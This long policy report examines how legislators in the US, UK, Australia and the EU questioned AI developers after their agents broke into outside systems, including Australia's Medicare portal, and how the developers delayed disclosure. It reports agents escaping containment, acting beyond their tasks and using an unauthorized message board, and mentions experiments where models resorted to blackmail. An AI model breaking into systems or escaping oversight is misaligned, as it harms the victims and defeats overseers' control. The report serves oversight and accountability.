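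Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on 10 September about its new model, GPT-6 Astra. He worried that Astra would be harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Sina's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* (2026), a repost of a Chinese news report, lists his demands. He wanted OpenAI to explain publicly which risk standards it had used to approve Astra's release and whether it had evaluated the model with US government agencies. He asked whether similar incidents had happened since those involving Hugging Face and the German website. He also told the company to give technical information to three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. He set a deadline of 17 September and said OpenAI should withdraw its models if it could not show that people could monitor them well enough.

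OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, responded to both senators' inquiries with one statement. "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report," he said, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He added that the report covered what had happened, what OpenAI had learned and how it was improving security.

Hawley had already cited the report and was asking largely for what OpenAI had left out of it, so it could answer little of what he wanted. OpenAI did give part of the reasoning he was after when it said in the report that it had not understood the warning in May. To check this, he would need the messages that staff sent at the time. OpenAI's account is wrong if they show someone explaining the danger to a manager, and probably right if they show staff treating the message board as a harmless oddity.

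The report was even less useful to Van Hollen. OpenAI published it eight days before releasing Astra on 3 September, so it could not show how OpenAI made the final decision to release the model or cover any incident after 26 August. Van Hollen was mostly asking about the company's current product, but Evans's statement addressed its past conduct.

Still, Evans was speaking to reporters on the day the inquiries became public, before either deadline, so his statement is poor evidence of what OpenAI would tell the senators in a formal reply. The reply to Casar is better evidence, because the company had three weeks to prepare it and relied on the same report.

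Blumenthal's letter of 9 September was the hardest to answer with that report. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorized. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and whether the two organizations had seen the prompts and logs for the whole operation. METR and Redwood could confirm or dispute OpenAI's answers to both questions.

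Van Hollen had asked only about incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could have answered him truthfully without mentioning the Medicare breach, which happened the month before the break-in, but it had to mention the breach to answer Blumenthal honestly.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament.

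| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal. | 88 |
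| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach. | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public. | 97 |
| 23 November | The government tables the emails and messages. | 157 |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The two dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in the United States. An Associated Press report gives 18 July, probably by mistake.

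OpenAI says it found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That is a reasonable explanation for the first 54 days, but not for the next 29, when OpenAI knew about the breach and had not told the victim. The company may have wanted to establish first whether the agent had seen patients' records, but it could have sent a short warning while it checked. It later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen them, and that the exposure involved aggregate data and file names (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*).

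Hugging Face had already announced its break-in when OpenAI went public, a day after making the connection. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell even the victim about the Medicare incident, which nobody outside the company knew about. This fits the theory that companies disclose faster when they expect others to find out. But the attack on Hugging Face was also larger and more urgent, and two incidents are too few to show which factor explains the faster disclosure.

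The dates also make OpenAI's reply to Casar look worse. In question 13, he asked how often an internal model had entered a system without permission in the past year, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to any government body or affected third party. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach at least 19 days before it replied, so it had at least one case to report. According to Casar, it gave no number. OpenAI may have wanted to tell Australia before Congress, which would have been right, but it could have given a number without naming the country. The people who drafted the reply may also not have known what the security team had found.

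OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the breach at all, because Australia's security agencies had not noticed it in 83 days and might never have.

### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address the public can use to report security problems. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had "identified" and stated what the model had been able to read. The email disclosed the essential facts, but it read like a tip from a researcher who had found a flaw in somebody else's software, and a busy official could easily have missed that OpenAI's own agent had broken in.

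In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Albanese says OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and calls the way it did so unacceptable. He complained to Altman about both. OpenAI said in a statement that it had reviewed activity involving several Australian government departments and found that "our models took actions we did not intend". In it, the company accepted that something had gone wrong but did not address the delay.

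The government was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but the technical briefing took place 12 days later. According to Information Age, the documents show that OpenAI also caused delays during this period. They also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, so the government, like the company, wanted to control the timing.

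The full extent of the problem was still unclear when Albanese spoke. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were "potentially compromised". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the Medicare information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. He was more concerned that the agent had broken in without anyone asking it to.

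Fatima Payman, a senator for Western Australia, obtained the most detailed account of the delay without an answer from OpenAI. She asked the government for its records, and Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages. They include the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach. Emails written at the time are better evidence than what an executive remembers months later, and the government could supply them whether or not Altman accepted the Senate inquiry's call to appear. But the records mostly cover what officials knew and did. To find out why OpenAI waited until September, senators would need the company's messages from August, or testimony from the people who decided when to send the email.

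The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why security agencies had missed the breach. The government is considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. It had not committed to such a law in its April response to the Senate.

### Who decides when to disclose

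Anthropic faced similar complaints in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September but did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. One official said, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

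Curi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI often release bad news on Friday nights and weekends, when fewer people are paying attention. Regulators do not know whether the companies are trying to limit the damage before they sell shares to the public or whether their staff are inexperienced. The companies want clearer rules on reporting incidents and say the administration's process is not straightforward.

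The company decides how long its review lasts, so it can use "when our review was complete" to justify almost any delay. Waiting for a review to finish can still be sensible, because an early warning may name the wrong victim or understate the harm. A legislator could ask Anthropic when it first had good evidence that a model had affected a government website, and what it still needed to learn before it could warn the agency.

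## Four companies before a House of Commons committee in October 2026

The break-ins also led to questions in the UK, which had no law on the safety of frontier models. On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of AI companies and other researchers. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finished by hearing from AISI and senior civil servants. Five weeks later it published a report listing ten gaps in the UK's rules.

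### Letters to the AI minister

Members of Parliament questioned the government first. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked four questions about the Hugging Face break-in and requested a reply by 18 September.

Her most useful question was which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, because anyone can check the answer against the law. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly enough before release, which a minister could answer with "very confident" without giving her any information. If she had asked which models AISI had tested before release and what it had found, she would have received a more informative answer or a clear refusal.

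Onwurah's other four questions concerned Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, and had advised the prime minister on AI. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what "specific conflicts-of-interest assessment" the government had made before agreeing to it. That question is hard to answer vaguely because the government would have to identify an assessment or admit that it made none.

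Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, sent Narayan a separate letter on 16 September about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied a week later. He confirmed that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before, but said he had published an article in the Times, and enclosed a copy. His denial is clear, but it covers only letters to Cabinet colleagues that week, so it does not rule out an earlier letter or a conversation.

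On policy, Narayan wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which commits it to nothing. He may have had nothing firmer to say, because ministers cannot announce a policy that the government has not agreed.

He was more specific about other countries. Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* on 28 September that Narayan wanted the UK to take a lead in dealing with AI's threats. Hardening defenses is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the hospitals, banks and agencies that an AI agent might attack, and it does not settle what the agent's developer has to do.

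### An invitation and three questions

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited the four companies to appear (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, described them as "summoned", but the invitation created no legal duty to attend. All four came, although Google and OpenAI had declined Onwurah's invitation to the copyright hearing the year before.

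The New York City Council had needed more pressure to get several of the same companies to its hearing eight days earlier. Speaker Julie Menin said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to appear only after the council threatened to use its subpoena power, according to 高, in *AI风险吹哨人”作证*. The Commons committee could not have compelled Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, to appear, because it has no power to summon members of the House of Lords. It could have tried to summon a different Anthropic employee in the UK.

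The committee published three examples of what it might ask. Each leaves room for an answer that sounds like a yes and settles little.

| Subject | What the committee might ask | What a company could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Should companies decide for themselves whether a model needs independent safety tests, or should the law require tests before release? | Who does the tests, and whether a failed test stops the release |
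| Incidents | Do companies accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents? | Which incidents are serious, who receives the report and how soon |
| Competition | What prevents a race to the bottom in safety, and which international requirements should be mandatory? | Whether the company itself has ever cut its tests short |

The question about testing is flawed because its first half concerns "independent safety testing", while its second half is only about whether "pre-release safety testing" should be mandatory. A company could say yes to the second half and mean that it should test its own models, as it already does.

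The question about incidents lists four examples, which are deceptive behavior, circumvented safeguards, unauthorized replication, and evidence that people may be losing control. Taken literally, the first two would produce a huge number of reports, because developers often provoke deception deliberately in tests and users get around safeguards every day. A company could therefore have good reasons to object to the list and still agree that incidents should be reported, so the committee needed to ask each company which incidents it would report.

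A deadline matters as much as the definition. 高 reports that from November, New York State will require AI companies to report major safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI had documented the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August. If a 72-hour limit had applied from that date, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed the Australian agency. MPs could ask each company whether it would send the UK the reports it has to send New York, at the same time. The company would have to write those reports anyway, so the cost of writing them would be a weak reason to refuse.

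The question about competition is the easiest to answer in general terms, since any company can say that it takes safety seriously and hopes its rivals do too. By the time of the hearing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on rival developers to slow down together. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, and an agreement among rivals to delay their products could break competition law. Companies that ask for binding rules may therefore want a restriction they cannot safely adopt alone. They may also want rules that suit them better than their competitors. The details of the rules they propose are the best evidence of which motive is stronger.

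None of the three questions calls for a fact about a particular model. The answers can show what companies think the law should be, but not whether any company's safety claims are true.

### The former employees

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four witnesses on the first panel. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler had both worked at OpenAI. Aengus Lynch had worked with Anthropic on experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, is now chief scientist at Resolution, which he co-founded. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, was not on the list, although Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (2026) had reported that he had been invited to give evidence to Parliament.

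Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he left OpenAI because he came to believe it would not behave responsibly in creating superintelligence. These are judgments, so a company's witness could reject them without disputing any facts.

Some of Kokotajlo's other evidence was easier to check. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that OpenAI had kept some internal research and forecasts from being published. OpenAI should still have the drafts and the messages about them. The committee could ask for a list of the safety research that staff wanted to publish and managers stopped, with the reason for each decision. Some reasons can be good, such as that a forecast is badly argued or a paper may help attackers.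 But if managers mostly stopped work that made the company look bad, self-interest would be the more likely explanation.

Adler said that people at OpenAI had resisted describing the technology as "dangerous". Policy executives learn about models partly from what researchers write, so if researchers avoid the word, an executive can honestly tell a committee that nobody has warned of danger. A committee would do better to ask what the model did in tests than whether anyone at the company considers it dangerous.

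Both men had left OpenAI in 2024, well before the break-ins, so their first-hand knowledge was old, and Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since. They also had commitments of their own. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which may benefit from laws that require such standards. But Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement so that he could speak freely, even though he expected to lose his equity.

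Koopman also reports that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%. This is weak evidence about Anthropic because it is one employee's opinion, reported secondhand. It would still have given MPs a good reason to ask Lord Booth-Smith whether Anthropic asks its safety researchers for such estimates and, if so, what the range is.

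### The companies' witnesses

Hearing the critics first let MPs put specific allegations to the companies within the hour. The companies' lawyers had no time to draft a reply, although the first panel was public and the witnesses could have listened to it. AISI came last, so MPs could also check what the companies had just said about working with it. But the former employees had no chance to say what the companies' answers had omitted. The committee could fix this by asking the former employees for written comments on the transcript.

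The companies' panel was due to start at 3 p.m. and AISI's at 4 p.m., so the four companies shared an hour if the session kept to its timetable. Asking each company all three published questions would have left five minutes per answer, including any follow-up, and no time for the former employees' allegations.

The public summaries of the session contain far more about the critics than about the companies. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a short Ukrainian article based on a WIRED report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic urged MPs to regulate AI. The table classifies each company's answer using the labels introduced earlier, or marks it "unknown" where neither that article nor the committee's statement gives the company's position.

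| Company | Witness | Reported position | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon, head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | MPs should regulate AI | Partial answer to the questions on testing and incidents |
| Anthropic | Lord Booth-Smith, head of policy for the same region | MPs should regulate AI | Partial answer to the same questions |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter, senior director | Unknown | Unknown |
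| Meta | Rob Sherman, vice-president for global policy | Unknown | Unknown |

"Partial" describes only the reported position, and Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith may have gone on to say exactly which tests and reports they would accept. "Unknown" does not mean that Larter or Sherman avoided a question.

The companies disagreed. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He did not say which company took which side. OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted rules that the other two opposed, or all four may have wanted rules but disagreed about their content.

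Disarray among the companies is more useful to a legislator than agreement, even though the word is a criticism, because companies can only disagree if they have taken definite positions. If one company accepts a rule, its rivals will also find it harder to claim that the rule is unworkable. The committee could send all four the same draft rule, such as one requiring them to give AISI every frontier model 30 days before release, and ask each to accept it or name the part it rejects.

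At least three of the four witnesses had policy jobs, and the fourth, Larter, has also spent much of his career in AI policy. People with that background can say what their company would accept from Parliament, which is what the published questions were about, but they are less able to say what happened in a test. For example, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board in May and did not grasp what it meant. Duff Gordon was unlikely to know first-hand why they hadn't, and anything he said about it would probably have come from a briefing or OpenAI's published report.

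The companies could have sent technical staff as well. Anthropic had done so in New York, where Logan Graham testified. The committee could ask each company to bring one person who negotiates with governments and one who has run the safety tests.

Booth-Smith knew the government unusually well. He was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street when the government founded AISI in 2023. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director and a witness on the next panel, was Sunak's adviser on AI. These ties make Onwurah's question about Clifford more pressing, because AISI depends on the goodwill of companies that recruit from the same small group of people. The ties do not show that either man did anything wrong, and the men's experience may help the two organizations work together.

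The final panel also included Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, a director general at the business department. Byrne said that senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Narayan's letter three weeks earlier had implied much the same, but the officials' answer was more useful to MPs, who now knew that no decision had been made and could press for one.

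### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The committee agreed its first report on 10 November, four weeks after the session, and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party, so the criticism did not come mainly from the government's opponents.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that people and businesses will not get the full benefit of AI unless they trust it, and that the recent incidents have damaged that trust. The committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labor productivity growth. It puts the gain at up to £38 billion in extra output each year, which corresponds to the top of that range; the bottom would be about £12 billion. The committee's argument that safety rules will speed up the use of AI is plausible for hospitals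 and banks, which are accountable for their suppliers' failures. It is less certain for ordinary users, who often adopt products they do not much trust. Rules can also delay useful products.

Most of the ten gaps the committee names are things missing from UK law, so it did not need candid answers from companies to establish them. Developers could still have helped it judge how much each gap matters.

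| Gap | What a developer could tell the committee |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | What level of risk would make it cancel a release |
| No legal power to get access to models | Which models it withheld from AISI before release |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Which of its published claims outsiders have checked |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | What its unreleased models have done without permission |
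| No required evidence of safety before release | Which tests were unfinished on the day of its last release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | How many serious incidents it has not disclosed |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | Whether it would delay a model if AISI objected |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | What it checks before it publishes a model's weights |
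| Inadequate liability and compensation | Which harms it would agree to pay for |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | What its contracts forbid staff to disclose |

The report's statement that frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks" depends more on testimony. The committee supports it with five answers from its oral evidence, between questions 6 and 23. The inquiry opened with the former employees and researchers, so these early answers almost certainly came from them, not the companies. For the danger of misuse, the committee cites a speech by the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* (Smith, 2026) reported that the MI5 head named AI as a potential threat to national security on the day of the hearing.

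The gaps on access, verification and evidence before release overlap, but closing one would not close the others. Suppose a developer says its safeguards block 99% of requests for help making a weapon. With access to the model, AISI can try its own requests and may get a different figure. To verify the developer's figure, someone independent also needs the original requests, the model's replies and the rules for scoring them. If the developer does not have to supply all this until after the launch, the public may already be using a model whose safeguards fail.

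The committee also points out that, under the voluntary system, nothing has to happen "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI concluded that the safeguards blocked only 80% of those requests, the developer could still release the model. A legal right of access would help AISI discover such a disagreement, but to act on it, the government would need the power to stop a release.

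Any such powers would be hard to use abroad. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, so a developer would have to cooperate or lose its British customers. New York City is considering a similar approach. According to 高, one bill would forbid companies to sell or deploy an AI system in the city until outside experts had reviewed it. The proposed fine is $25,000, which a large developer could easily treat as a business expense.

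A sales condition would do little about open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and anyone in Britain can download them without buying anything. The developer also cannot recall those copies after finding a fault. The committee observes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models, and it lists irreversible release as a separate gap.

The committee also says that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. At the New York hearing, Menin asked companies how large the risk of catastrophe was, and none gave a figure. If the government set an official limit, legislators could instead ask whether a model meets it and what evidence shows this. Nobody can yet measure the risk of catastrophe, so the government would have to begin with limits on things that testers can count, such as safeguard failures.

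The committee does not think any single law would be enough. It sets out five approaches that may be needed together: specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

The duty to prevent harm could have the greatest effect on evasive answers, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. If Parliament copied this for AI, a developer that said it could not have prevented a failure would have to prove it in court with records and expert witnesses. But a careful developer might also be prosecuted for a failure that nobody understood at the time, and might therefore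 release fewer useful models in Britain.

On incidents, the committee had said in October that it would compare what it heard with the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill mainly requires essential services and their suppliers, such as data centers, to report attacks on their own systems. Victims can report only what they notice. Australia's government did not notice the Medicare breach, so only a duty on the developer would have produced a report.

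### The prime minister's reply

A committee report does not bind ministers or companies. By convention, the government replies within two months, so it has until 18 January 2027. Byrne got an earlier response on 30 November, when he questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham at a hearing. He asked about companies starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", and how the government would protect the country.

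Burnham answered by quoting a letter he had received from AISI the day before, which he promised to publish that afternoon. AISI wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". The government was clearly willing to share more than in January, when Narayan had refused even to say which companies' released models AISI had tested. The letter also gave MPs a public body's assessment of what developers do internally, instead of only the developers' own accounts.

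In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report. Byrne has an obvious interest in saying so. Burnham said he wanted people to see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", which is not a promise to legislate.

The government's formal reply should be easier to judge, because the committee numbered the gaps it identified and ministers can accept or reject each one. The Australian government grouped its answers to a Senate committee by theme, which made it hard to see what it had left out. Byrne's committee has said it will keep its inquiry open and return to unanswered questions, so it can ask again about any gap the government skips or any question the four companies leave unanswered.

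## What the European Parliament can learn from companies and from the AI Office

The European Parliament cannot compel a developer to attend a hearing or punish it for an incomplete answer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that give incomplete answers to questions from its AI Office. But much of what the AI Office learns is confidential, so members of the European Parliament (MEPs) may never see it.

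### Anthropic's two invitations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organizations, most of them American, a preview so that they could fix their software first. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, to a debate on 6 May, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

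Anthropic sent nobody, citing the "short notice" of the invitation, which is a fair excuse if the invitation arrived only days before the debate. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called the company's absence "extremely worrying" in Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Anthropic had already briefed the Commission on the model's "cyber capabilities and risks". The Commission had held four or five meetings with the company by 11 May, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. So Anthropic had people who could explain Mythos to EU officials in private, though perhaps none of them were free that day.

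MEPs had to question the officials instead. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to defend itself. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, described the legal powers her office would gain in August. But the Commission did not yet have access to Mythos, so its officials could not check what Anthropic had told them about it.

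The committee held a second hearing on 14 July, almost ten weeks later, so short notice was no longer an excuse. It had asked for Heck, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, who had joined its technical staff in April. SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*, a summary of a Politico report, calls the hearing the first of its kind in Brussels on the risks of advanced AI. MEPs complained that a technical expert might not be able to answer policy questions. They also thought Greenberg was reading out his answers, and some wondered whether AI had written them.

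Their first complaint is only partly fair. The House of Commons later had the opposite problem, because the companies sent mostly policy executives. MEPs could have asked a technical witness how Mythos behaved in tests and how Anthropic protected the model's weights. But Heck would have been better placed to discuss Europe's dependence on American decisions. In June the US government had made Anthropic block foreign nationals from using Mythos and another model, Fable, and had then lifted the restrictions.

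Van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to keep Europeans safe, keep the model out of the wrong hands and prevent anyone from using it "for geopolitical gain". White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg described Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing software flaws. It had grown to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and participants had found more than 10,000 flaws in the first month.

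Those figures partly answer the first question, but they don't show how many of the organizations were European or how many of the flaws had been fixed. On geopolitics, Greenberg said Anthropic would work with the US government to find "a sustainable framework". He could hardly have promised more, because an American company has to obey American law. He would have helped MEPs more by telling them plainly that Washington could cut off their access again. White's article is a summary, so Greenberg may have said more than it reports.

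One absence and one hearing, both involving the same company, cannot show how developers usually treat the Parliament. Its committees also publish recordings and short minutes instead of full transcripts, which makes exchanges harder to compare with those in Washington, London or Canberra.

Working groups can be even harder to follow. The Parliament has a joint working group on the AI Act, which held an exchange with national parliaments in April 2026, according to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. A similar group monitors the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. In the European Parliament's *Working Group on the Implementation of the Digital Markets Act*, the group's chair described meetings with Microsoft and ByteDance as substantive and informative, but an outsider can't learn from that description which questions the companies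 avoided.

### Amazon's access badges

The Parliament's main sanction against a company that won't attend hearings is to withdraw its lobbyists' entry badges. In February 2024 it withdrew the badges of 14 Amazon lobbyists at the request of its employment committee. Amazon had declined to attend hearings on its working conditions in 2021 and January 2024, and MEPs had been unable to arrange visits to its warehouses in December 2023. Amazon said that it was willing to talk but that the January hearing was one-sided. Monsanto, the only company to lose its badges before Amazon, had refused to attend a hearing in 2017.

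Losing the badges was embarrassing and inconvenient, but it did not stop Amazon from lobbying. Its staff could still meet MEPs elsewhere, and trade associations representing Amazon kept their own badges. The sanction also did not give MEPs the information they wanted about the warehouses.

The rule on withdrawing badges would be even less useful against a company that attends and answers badly. It covers only a refusal to attend without sufficient justification, so a developer can keep its badges by sending a witness who cannot answer the main questions. Anthropic could offer a justification for its absence in May, and it sent someone in July.

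### The AI Office's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep about their models, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, which are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Developers may have to provide access to the model, including its source code.

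Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with A$25,000 for contempt of the Australian Senate. Sioli told MEPs that in extreme cases the Commission may also restrict a model's availability in Europe.

Developers risk a fine if they intentionally or negligently supply the Commission with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" covers many of the evasive answers that legislators receive. If a developer gives a number but leaves out the names the Commission also asked for, the omission may be an offense, whereas a witness who did this at a parliamentary hearing would risk only another question.

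All three articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers' duties began a year earlier, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* points out, so for a year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the AI Office's powers over developers still began on time.

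Lawyers question whether the Act covers the incidents in which agents broke into outside systems, because these happened during tests and the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argues that the Act covers dangerous hacking abilities from the start of training if the developer plans to offer the model in Europe. If the courts take the narrower view, the Commission's powers will be weakest over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

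### Confidential reports under the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that some signatories also belong to an AI Office-led task force, which first met on 30 January 2026 and discusses guidance and research.

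A signatory gives the AI Office a general framework for managing the risks of its most capable models and a separate report on each of these models, normally by the time of release. In the report, the signatory explains how it tested the model, what safeguards it uses and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This makes it harder for a developer to show only its best results, as the salesman in Milgrom's model does. Five samples can show whether the developer scored the answers sensibly, but they are too few to estimate how often a safeguard fails. The AI Office can ask for more.

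The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. An MEP who reads a summary therefore sees what the developer chose to include, as with a system card.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send the first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to earlier coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But when Representative Casar asked OpenAI whether it had told any agencies, it named none. It may have thought he meant American agencies, but it could easily have mentioned the EU notification.

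Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said it would hold back frontier AI in Europe. He did not list the measures, but his complaint about scope has some basis. For example, the Code generally requires tests by independent outsiders, while the Act requires tests but does not say who must conduct them.

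The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission can also use Article 91 to demand much of what signatories report. MEPs could ask Meta which measures it rejected and what it gives the AI Office instead.

### The first requests for information

In late August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the developers.

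Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Casar had also found OpenAI's published reports insufficient but could only write again, whereas the AI Office could back its requests with fines.

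The two companies have since replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organizations in the EU. An investigation would not necessarily mean that the replies were evasive, since a full and honest answer could also reveal that a developer had broken the rules.

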